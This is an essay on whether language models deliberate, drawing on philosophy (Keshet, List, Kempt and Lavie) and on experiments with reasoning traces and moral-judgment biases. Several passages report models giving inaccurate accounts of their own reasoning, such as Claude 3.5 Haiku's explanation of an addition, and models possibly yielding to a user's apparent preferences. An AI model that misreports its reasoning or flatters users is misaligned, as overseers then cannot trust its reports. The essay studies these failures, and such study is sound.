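People often give the wrong reasons for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

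Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes such behaviour, much as an observer would. Position doesn't occur to anyone as a reason for liking a pair of stockings because, unlike knitting and sheerness, it isn't a plausible one.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the face they had rejected had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

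These experiments make it unreasonable to treat misreporting alone as proof that a system doesn't deliberate. If failing to report an influence were proof, the shoppers' behaviour would count against human deliberation in general. A person can weigh two job offers carefully, choose one for the reasons they considered and still not know that the interviewer's friendly manner affected how they weighed them.

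The comparison with people supports the claim that language models deliberate less than it may seem to. The shoppers had nothing to weigh, because the stockings were the same, and the participants who were shown the wrong face were explaining a choice they hadn't made. The studies show that people can sincerely and fluently give reasons that played no part in a choice, but not that they had deliberated. A model that misreports its reasons shares this human failing, but the evidence that people deliberate comes from elsewhere, such as how they change their plans when they learn that an assumption was false.

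Both experiments asked for an explanation after a choice, so they are closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59 than to a trace written before an answer. A better human comparison for such a trace is thinking aloud while solving a problem. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are currently thinking far more reliably than they can later explain the causes of their behaviour. But people who think aloud can usually solve the same problem in silence, whereas a model may need the text it writes to reach the answer. A trace can therefore matter more to the result than spoken thoughts do and still be a worse report of what produced it.

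## The argument that written steps only simulate deliberation

Someone who has talked through a decision can usually name the considerations that counted and accepts that others may question them. Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models have no such relation to what they write, however much apparent reasoning comes before the answer. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility, and its short passage on chain of thought relies on a wider argument, which runs roughly as follows:

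1. Only an agent that makes commitments and can answer for them is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states are about something for the agent itself. It must also regard its actions as its own.
3. Probabilities of outputs given inputs, learned from data, fully describe how a language model works.
4. A model's outputs therefore get their meaning from people, and they are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons".
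5. Random sampling makes the outputs vary, but it doesn't make the model their author.
6. Language models are therefore not morally responsible. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

Intrinsic intentionality is meant to cover a shopper's thought that she has run out of eggs, which is about eggs whether or not anybody interprets it. It is meant to exclude the word "eggs" on her shopping list, which is about eggs only because someone wrote it and someone will read it. Keshet puts a model's text in the same category as the list.

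The passage on chain of thought applies this to models that write steps:

1. The mechanism that generates the steps is the same one that generates all of a model's text, and it follows learned statistical patterns.
2. When a method produces several alternatives, it selects among them by likelihood, by consistency or by an outside score.
3. Nothing in this process recognises a consideration as a reason or endorses a conclusion.
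4. The result can therefore simulate parts of reasoning, but it isn't deliberation.

Keshet's example is a model that produces several explanations and keeps the most frequent one, which fairly describes self-consistency, the method of voting over several traces. If 22 traces end in 9 and 18 end in 27, the voting program returns 9, even if the best argument is among the 18. The model never processes the traces together, and the program counts only the final answers, so no part of the procedure weighs one argument against another.

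In an ordinary trace from a reasoning model, by contrast, no outside program picks between finished alternatives. Suppose a user asks whether to drive to a wedding or take the train. The model may write that the train is cheaper, then that the last one leaves before dinner ends, and then recommend driving. The remark about the last train is part of the input when the model writes its conclusion, and may change that conclusion. The claim about selection doesn't cover this case, so the argument has to rest on the claim that a statistical mechanism wrote every word.

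### What a statistical description rules out

The philosopher Christian List argues that a true low-level description of a system doesn't make a higher-level description false. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he points out that engineers can describe the same computer as electricity flowing through chips, a series of logical operations or a running program. People can also be described at several levels. A complete account of a voter's neurons would leave out which party she preferred and why, but it wouldn't show that she had voted for no reason.

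Keshet therefore needs something about statistical mechanisms in particular that excludes reasons. Learning patterns from text doesn't exclude them, because how a system learned something doesn't settle what it learned. A child who sees thousands of sums may memorise them or pick up a method that works on new ones. Similarly, some of the small transformers that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained on clock arithmetic used the middle step they had written and others skipped it, depending on how many errors their training data contained. All of them were probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, so describing a model that way doesn't show whether it uses the steps it writes.

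List chooses the level at which to explain an action by looking for what made the difference to it. For example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. His arm would have stayed down without that intention, and with it his arm would still have gone up in slightly different circumstances, even if the exact pattern of activity in his brain had been different. The intention therefore explains the action better than the brain pattern does.

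The wedding trace allows a similar test. If deleting the remark about the timetable makes the model choose the train, but rewording it leaves the choice of the car unchanged, then the remark's content explains the choice better than its particular tokens do. This would show that a process can be both statistical and guided by the content of its steps. It wouldn't prove that the model recognised a reason, since the result of a long-division program also depends on the content of its digits.

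In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. They argue that because both models predict tokens, token prediction can't explain why the first does well on the sport's history and badly on how to whisk an egg. On their view, an explanation has to mention what each model has learned about how words and sentences in its subject fit together.

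Their other argument is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the makers sold it as a toy and improved it for that purpose. By contrast, although people use WD-40 as a lubricant, its makers designed it to displace water and, as far as the three philosophers know, never reworked the basic product for lubrication. The philosophers think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

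Murray Shanahan had argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that further training changes much less than this. On his view, a model trained on people's ratings still represents the distribution of human language, only slightly skewed towards what the raters like. Developers could get much the same result by adding enough text by raters to the original training data. That was a reasonable account of 2022 models, but it fits R1-Zero less well, because DeepSeek's checker rewarded correct answers whether or not people would have written or liked the steps that led to them. The change of function doesn't refute Keshet either, though, since a chess program trained to win doesn't deliberate merely because winning is its function.

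The label "next-token predictor" also describes only the core of many systems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts it as a description of the mechanism but calls it misleading as a complete account. When a model can use tools, its predictions determine which actions the system takes, and the results become part of the model's next input. GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

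Keshet's premise about intrinsic meaning matters less for logic than it seems to. Shanahan thinks it is harder to deny that language models reason than to deny that they have beliefs, because the validity of an inference doesn't depend on its subject matter. Anyone told that every squirgle is splonky and that Gilfred is a squirgle can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what a squirgle is. A system could make this inference correctly without any contact with the world.

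Shanahan still didn't think a model's arguments deserved full trust. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, can be trusted because each cause in the computation corresponds to a step in the logic. To trust a language model in the same way, researchers would have to find a similar mechanism inside it. Part of Keshet's claim can therefore be tested, and the evidence so far is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, much as a person might explain it. They also found that the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its actual calculation.

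### Sampling, with and without the dice

Keshet is right that randomness isn't authorship. A roulette wheel can land on many numbers without choosing any of them. So a model that gives different answers to the same prompt isn't necessarily choosing between them. But Keshet's point doesn't show that the model isn't choosing.

With greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, a model can write the whole wedding trace, with the same options and the same objection to the train. If it still isn't deliberating, the explanation must be that it doesn't recognise reasons or own its conclusions, not that its words were sampled.

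Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, call an LLM's text generation stochastic, or random, even under greedy decoding, because training started from random settings and produced a model that encodes frequencies and correlations. But chance in a system's history doesn't make its present behaviour random. Chance also affected how every human brain developed, and we don't conclude from this that every human decision is random.

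The same paper gives an example of why the word "random" needs care. Jones wears a suit on exactly the days when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to his colleagues, but someone who has seen the coin can predict them perfectly. Whether a process counts as random can therefore depend on which facts the description includes.

List uses a similar idea to argue that a deterministic program can have alternatives. The program's full state allows only one action, but its goals and information alone may allow several, and he thinks these are the possibilities that matter for choice. Some readers will suspect that the alternatives exist only because describing the program by its goals and information leaves out the details that determine what it does. Fischer and Ravizza's account avoids this dispute because it doesn't require alternatives.

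Sampling can still affect how much control a process has. Ville Kokko raises this kind of objection to List, arguing that indeterminism at the psychological level threatens free will when it involves a loss of control, which he connects with responsiveness to reasons. Suppose a model reads a loan application, writes down the considerations on each side, and then gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%. The same considerations lead to a refusal in three runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of approval to 84%, since 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84, and greedy decoding makes approval certain. The considerations therefore control the decision to a degree that a developer can adjust by changing the decoding settings.

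In a long trace, sampling also influences which considerations come up, but this is less of a threat to control. If a chance remark reminds someone of a drawback to a job offer, she can still weigh that drawback properly.

Keshet also claims that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining, which uses existing text, but not of training in which models learn from their own traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training sampled 16 outputs per question at a temperature of 1, with 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that is about 5.3 million sampled outputs.

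The method needs sampling to produce different attempts at each question, so that training can favour those with higher rewards. Greedy decoding would produce the same output 16 times for each question, and all 16 would get the same reward. Each reward would equal the group's average, so r − mean of r would be zero and training would not favour any output over another. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a later stage of R1's training, the developers lowered the temperature to 0.7 because higher settings produced incoherent text.

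This corrects a factual error in Keshet's argument and makes it hard to describe reasoning models as a fixed set of text statistics with some randomness added at the end, because their tendencies depend partly on which of their own attempts succeeded. But selecting among random attempts isn't choosing, either. Grzankowski and colleagues compare reinforcement learning to natural selection, in which successful variants become more common. Natural selection doesn't deliberate, and it has produced some animals that do and many that don't, so knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell whether it deliberates.

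### Four objections and Keshet's replies

Keshet answers four objections, the first from Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Keshet replies that the stance describes how people predict a system and leaves open whether the system's states mean anything to the system itself.

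The reply works against the claim that usefulness settles the matter, but less well against List, who treats a good explanation as evidence of a real capacity. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, though holding one isn't the same as being able to drive. Similarly, if beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour better than anything else does, that is some evidence that it has them. Shanahan's example of a person who says her watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed fails this condition, because the lack of an automatic update explains the wrong time just as well.

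Functionalism, the target of the second reply, is the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. A functionalist might say that a model with the right internal organisation has the mental states that go with it. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it or that it owns what it produces.

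But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. The two imaginary models that worked out a train's arrival time wrote identical text, but only one used its steps. A functionalist would count them as different, so pointing out that outward equivalence isn't enough doesn't refute functionalism. Keshet also says that complex internal organisation wouldn't be enough without intrinsic significance. That amounts to saying functionalism is false. It may be, but a functionalist will want an argument that doesn't already assume so.

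Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Keshet accepts this, provided that the agent responds to reasons and can regard the action as its own. But Keshet argues that language models meet neither condition, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern what they do.

The weak point of this argument is its contrast between correlations and reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, whatever the mechanism is made of. A learned statistical mechanism might respond to a sensible range of reasons, or it might respond to the order of the answer options. Finding out which requires experiments on behaviour, not just a description of how models generate text. This objection doesn't affect Keshet's other condition, that agents regard their actions as their own.

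The philosopher Frank Martela reached the opposite conclusion from Keshet. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his 2025 study of two agents built on language models. Drawing on Dennett and List, Martela concluded that generative AI has goal-directed agency, makes genuine choices and controls its actions. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a system could meet List's three conditions without committing to any conclusion as its own. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List on similar grounds, arguing that his framework is structurally ambiguous about functional autonomy.

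The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments and so appear to be moral agents. Keshet replies that a model can produce moral language without taking a stand. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two positions or treat either as authoritative.

The argument is right that moral language doesn't show deliberation, since an actor playing a judge also produces it. The example is less convincing, because most people believe both that promises matter and that someone may break a lunch date to take an injured child to hospital, so the two texts might not conflict. One can also test whether a model can reconcile them by putting both into a single conversation and asking. It might identify the relevant difference, or it might abandon whichever position the user seems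 to dislike. Inconsistency between separate conversations is better evidence that nothing ties the model to what it wrote before than that its steps only simulate deliberation.

### Whose conclusion is it?

The case against ownership doesn't depend on whether the mechanism is statistical. Suppose two people in the same position ask a model whether to accept a job in Leeds, and it advises one to go and the other to stay. Neither conversation has access to the other. If the first user points out that the model misread the salary, the model may withdraw its advice to that user, but the second conversation continues as before, and a third user may get the withdrawn advice a week later.

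A human adviser who did this would be expected to explain it. With a language model, it isn't clear who or what should explain. The candidates include the single conversation, the parameters that all conversations share, the product and the company. Keshet describes the problem as the lack of a unified perspective from which the system could endorse or disown its outputs. This argument is stronger than the one from statistics because it identifies something that ordinary advisers have and a model answering in separate conversations lacks.

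Developers can supply some of the missing continuity by saving notes from one conversation and adding them to the next. But a record of what someone said isn't yet a commitment to it. A person could follow the plans in a stranger's diary exactly without being bound by them. To be committed to its earlier conclusions, a system with memory would also have to treat them as positions it must defend or give up.

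Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for this in one exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, using Brandom's account of commitment. The exchange began with the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose, that such companions can give "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency, and that regulation would be better than a ban.

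After the second prompt, Claude reconsidered in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, pointing out that governments regulate social media and dating apps rather than prohibit them. Muhammad objects that exploitation might justify more than regulation and that the comparison doesn't explain why it shouldn't. Claude also didn't revise its appeal to free choice, though targeted manipulation makes a choice less free.

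The third prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged the conflict with its earlier claim and wrote that a ban would become "more defensible". But it mostly discussed the findings as a hypothesis, and it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without adopting it.

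The wording of Claude's replies is weak evidence for this. Muhammad made up the findings for the test, so a careful person might also have answered conditionally. Someone who fully accepted the findings could still oppose a ban, for instance because a black market would be worse. One short exchange with one model also can't show much about models in general.

Muhammad has a more persuasive reply to the objection that people hedge too. When people dodge a conflict between their claims, others can return to it later, remind them of what they said and expect any correction to last. Commitment depends more on this practice than on what a person says at any one moment. In the exchange with Claude, the reader kept track of Claude's commitments, and nothing would have held Claude to a retraction after the conversation ended.

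Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, similarly distinguishes conforming to a regularity from following a norm. Someone who always turns left on the way home does nothing wrong if she turns right one evening, but if she had promised to turn left, she has broken her word. Sambrotta argues that current models only conform to regularities in their use of language.

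But people who talk to chatbots treat their statements as carrying commitments. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this leaves a gap, because speaking always creates commitments and entitlements, and treating the chatbot as a stand-in for someone else doesn't explain who has taken them on. That makes the chatbot look like the best candidate. The paper concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Keshet would presumably take the first option. The second suggests that ownership of commitments depends partly on practices that people could change, as they did in allowing companies to sign contracts.

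Within a single trace, a model can do something closer to owning a claim. It may write down a value, find that it contradicts the question, write "wait", and use a corrected value from there on. The correction changes the later steps and not only the tone, though it lasts only as long as the trace and no one else can hold the model to it.

The absence of ownership also doesn't show that the steps aren't reasoning, since a model, like the barrister, might reason well towards a conclusion it doesn't adopt. Keshet's argument that a model lacks moral responsibility because it lacks commitment is fairly strong. To conclude that the model doesn't respond to reasons at all, Keshet also needs the weaker claim about statistics.

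### Reasoning without understanding

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept much of Keshet's description of the models but draw a different conclusion. They argue that reasoning can be a behaviour that a system learns by imitating people who think out loud. A reasoning model writes steps, builds further steps on them, detects some of its errors and tries again. If this process solves problems and produces new information, they think it counts as a form of reasoning.

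Kempt and Lavie therefore reject the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a term Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine language without understanding it. A model that writes down an intermediate result may reach an answer it couldn't have reached otherwise, whereas a parrot gains nothing from listening to itself. They think the metaphor suited earlier models but now leads people to underestimate both the abilities and the risks of newer ones.

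Critics of this argument draw some of their support from human reasoning. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, long before they can state a principle. Adults use rules of thumb they have never understood, and much everyday thinking is fast and habitual. Someone may reliably divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works, but it would be odd to say that she hasn't worked out the answer.

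Kempt and Lavie also consider two bolder interpretations. One is that models are fuzzy reasoners, which work with vague degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The other is that the written steps describe symbolic reasoning that takes place inside the network. They leave the second open but find it implausible for many current cases, since the model would have to translate its own computations accurately into sentences. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums supports their caution.

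They concede that the models lack common sense and grounding, the connection to the world that people get from perception and experience. They also concede that the reasoning is brittle, because a wrong step can carry through to the answer. They hold that understanding and intentionality are useful for reasoning but not necessary. Keshet could agree with all of this and still deny that models deliberate, because none of it involves recognising a consideration as a reason or standing by a conclusion.

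Whether simulating something amounts to doing it depends on the thing simulated. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Step-by-step problem solving is more like addition, because a correct derivation is correct no matter who or what produced it. Taking on a commitment is more like the storm, since an actor who says wedding vows in a play isn't married afterwards. Kempt and Lavie make a good case that simulating problem solving amounts to doing it, but they don't try to argue the same for commitment.

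A purely behavioural standard has a drawback even for problem solving. The two models in the train example behave identically until someone edits their steps, yet only one of them gets its answer from the steps it wrote. Kempt and Lavie emphasise that a reasoning model learns from its own output, so their account seems to require that the answer depends on the steps. They treat this as a general feature of reasoning models, but the experiments on DeepSeek-R1 suggest that it holds for only some questions. If so, only some traces would count as simulated reasoning in their sense.

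Floridi and colleagues take a position between the view that language models only repeat patterns in text and the view that they reason. They focus on abduction, inferring a likely explanation from what one observes. In a made-up example, a user tells a model that Bob is lying unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and it favours slipping. Floridi and colleagues say that this reproduces the form of an investigator's explanation. The model has not tested its hypotheses, and it cannot find out which is true unless someone gives it tools or checks for it.

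That is a good reason not to rely on the explanation, but a weaker reason to deny that any inference took place. An investigator who had only the same two sentences couldn't examine the floor either, but her guess that Bob slipped would still be an inference. Floridi and colleagues grant that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways, but prefer to call this statistical inference.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion by a more formal route. Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. Højer treats a language model as a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on its current state. The state is the text in the model's context window, x, and the model assigns each possible continuation y a probability κ(y | x). Højer then describes what logical consistency would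 look like in such a system:

- Changes that preserve the logic of the text should barely affect the probabilities. If t(x) is the changed text, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most some small ε. Renaming the people in a word problem is a change of this kind.
- If y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should give it a probability κ(y | x) of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

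Training doesn't enforce either condition. It rewards the model for matching its data, so the model will be only as consistent as regularities in the data make it. Højer concludes that researchers should stop using the word "reasoning" and speak of inference, in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

The Markov description can't support that conclusion by itself, because it also fits a theorem prover running on a computer with finite memory. The prover's current state alone determines its next state, with probability 1, and the prover follows logical rules perfectly. Unlike a language model's design, the prover's design guarantees that each step is valid. People aren't guaranteed to reason validly either, and often they don't.

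The second condition also has a technical problem. Two conclusions follow from "if it rains, the match is off; if it snows, the school is shut; it is raining and snowing". A model can't give both a probability of 90% as the next sentence, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. A low probability for one may mean only that the model was more likely to write the other valid conclusion next. Both conditions could still be useful as rough measures of consistency if researchers allowed for this.

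A missing guarantee can also come from outside the model. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the basic procedure of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically. By that standard, the proof shows that a model working with a mathematician can produce very long chains of valid reasoning. The proof has no bearing on ownership, since Lean would certify it whether or not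 anyone stood by it.

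## How models respond to good and bad reasons

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, reasons control a model's conclusion only if different reasons would have led the model to a different conclusion. Researchers can investigate this by changing the reasons and running the model again. A proof checker can't show whether this condition is met, because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

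### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Suppose a model settles disputes over rental deposits. In one case the kitchen worktop has a burn, and the model lets the landlord keep the money. A researcher then adds a relevant fact, that photographs from before the tenancy show the same burn, and checks whether the decision changes. Separately, the researcher gives the tenant a different name, which is irrelevant, and checks whether the decision stays the same.

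Say the researcher does this for 200 disputes, and the model reverses its decision after 164 of the relevant changes (82%) and 30 of the irrelevant ones (15%). Random sampling may have caused some of the 30 reversals, so the researcher also reruns all 200 disputes unaltered. If 12 decisions (6%) change anyway, chance accounts for about six of the 15 percentage points and the irrelevant changes for about nine.

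| System | Decisions changed by relevant facts | Decisions changed by irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 82% | 15% |
| One that always favours the landlord | 0% | 0% |
| One that tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

The second system is perfectly stable but ignores every reason, and the third responds to half of the good reasons by chance, so neither rate means much without the other. The hint tests mostly measured the second rate, since a professor's unexplained opinion is a poor reason to change an answer.

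### Planting good and bad steps in a trace

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, tests how nine open-weight reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, respond when their own traces are changed while they are still working. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They stopped each trace at five points, from about 10% to 90% of the way through, made a change and had the model continue eight times.

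There were seven kinds of change. Two kept the reasoning sound, with another model either adding a correct next step or rewording everything so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. The other three added misleading text: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated subject.

In one problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is put in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) When the researchers inserted a false general rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the relation in the question. When they inserted a correct step instead, the model also wrote "Wait", but then tried the step on 23,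 got 523 and accepted it.

The table shows how often some of the models still reached the right maths answer when the change came about 10% of the way through the reasoning. It leaves out random characters, which were usually about as harmful as a wrong step.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
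| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 93.2% | 48.7% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% |

The larger models nearly always recovered from wrong steps and invented facts. QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of the logic problems correctly after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each step and the next. Recovery depended more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that began it. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model, but the smallest model solved 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

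None of the seven changes altered the right answer, so a model shows that it responds to reasons here by dropping a false statement and keeping a true one. A model that drops an invented fact because it conflicts with the question is responding to evidence. Accepting the correct step after checking it matters just as much, because a model that rejected every insertion would only be reacting to unfamiliar text.

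The recovery rates may still overstate how much the models corrected. The published example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem is actually right. It sets the new number equal to both 500 plus the original number and 12 less than nine times the original. A language model wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, and some of the others may have been harmless too.

A correct answer also may not show how the model handled an error in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes correcting a wrong step, bypassing it and carrying it forward. In one example, the trace falsely states that "not true" is true, and the model has to evaluate "not true, and false". It answers "false", which is correct whichever value it used for "not true", because anything combined with "and false" is false. Only the next written line shows that the model used the correct value, without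 mentioning the error. The case still counts as a bypass under one set of the study's grading instructions and as a correction under another.

### Doubt, length and style

To study how models recover from disruptions to their reasoning, von Recum and colleagues had a language model check whether each of the next 20 sentences cast doubt on what came before. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that reached the correct answer had a slightly higher share of these sentences.

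The researchers call doubt a central mechanism of recovery, and tested this by adding "Wait" right after the change in the logic problems. When the change was an unrelated opening early in the trace, "Wait" added 20.5 percentage points to the share of problems that most continuations solved. After an early wrong step, it added less than one point. Doubt evidently helps a model recover after going off topic. The evidence that it helps with wrong steps is weaker, partly because most models already recovered from those so often that they had little room to improve.

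The models often wrote a lot of extra text to recover. An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lengthened their reasoning by between 53% and 665% on average, while a wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% in all but one of the models. A person would skip a paragraph about the American Civil War and spend more time on the mistake. The exception, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so its extra text probably had little to do with correcting errors.

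Rewording instead reduced doubt. It removed hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote less than before, although the other two wrote more than three times as much. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, rewording correct steps did far more damage than adding a wrong one. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 reworded maths traces equivalent to the originals, so lost content can explain only part of the damage.

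This sensitivity counts against responsiveness to reasons, because a neat copy of someone's notes contains the same reasons as the original. But it isn't universal, since EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B did almost equally well with either version.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that reasoning models have little control over the form of their traces when a user specifies it. This is a different kind of control, since a model could be unable to change its style on request and still reach its conclusions for good reasons.

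### Recovery with and without thinking

In Xin's box puzzles, where thinking was off, no model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of edited traces. Reasoning training may not explain the difference, because the edited arrangements were also much harder to notice than a false rule that conflicts with the question. The format of one line per swap also left no natural place to redo the earlier swaps.

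Von Recum and colleagues compared how well two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained to think and one trained to reply directly, could find the first mistake in a finished piece of reasoning. On logical deduction, the thinking version scored 76.8% and the direct version 57.2%. On sorting words, they scored 50.8% and 2.8%. They were almost level on multistep arithmetic, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines how often models reach the right answer after making mistakes of their own. On MATH-500, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of cases and ordinary chat models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the chat models recovered more often. Even 40.8% is far below the rates for planted mistakes, probably because von Recum and colleagues tested those only on problems the models could already solve. A model that makes a mistake on its own may lack what it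 needs to recognise it.

### Moral questions asked two ways

Researchers disagree about the right answers to many moral questions, but they can still test models by making changes to a question that shouldn't affect the answer on any moral view. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people. Both the models and the people answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine questions that set self-interest against the common good.

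In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", so asking the opposite question could reverse their advice. In a second study, which used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and 474 new participants, the models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

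A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People and models answered questions about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. Answering no both times isn't strictly a contradiction, because it may be fine to help a roommate and also fine not to, but people showed a much smaller gap on the same questions.

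The preference for inaction is more ambiguous. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that prefers to do nothing may be giving that consideration too much weight rather than ignoring reasons. A model would fail more clearly if its answer changed with the wording when the case stayed the same. For example, it might approve of letting a law lapse but disapprove of the same outcome when someone calls it abolishing the law.

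A final study, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, looked for the source of the biases. The version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had tuned for chat showed both strongly. The version with only pretraining didn't, and neither did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This counts against the idea that statistical prediction itself causes such failures, because the version closest to pure prediction didn't show them.

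### Does reasoning make moral answers steadier?

A bias towards "no" could come from the word itself, its position or a preference for rejecting things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these with 1.35 million trials on ten models. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. An unbiased model would answer yes to the first question as often as it answered no to the second. The score is the first rate minus the second, so 0 means no bias and −1 means the model always answers no.

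With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first on the page. Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two gives the pull of the word, and half their difference gives the pull of the position:

word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Most of the bias was therefore toward the word "no", with some toward whichever option came last. Huang had fewer usable answers than planned for this setting, but the effect is very large. With thinking on, the model's overall score moved 0.70 points closer to zero.

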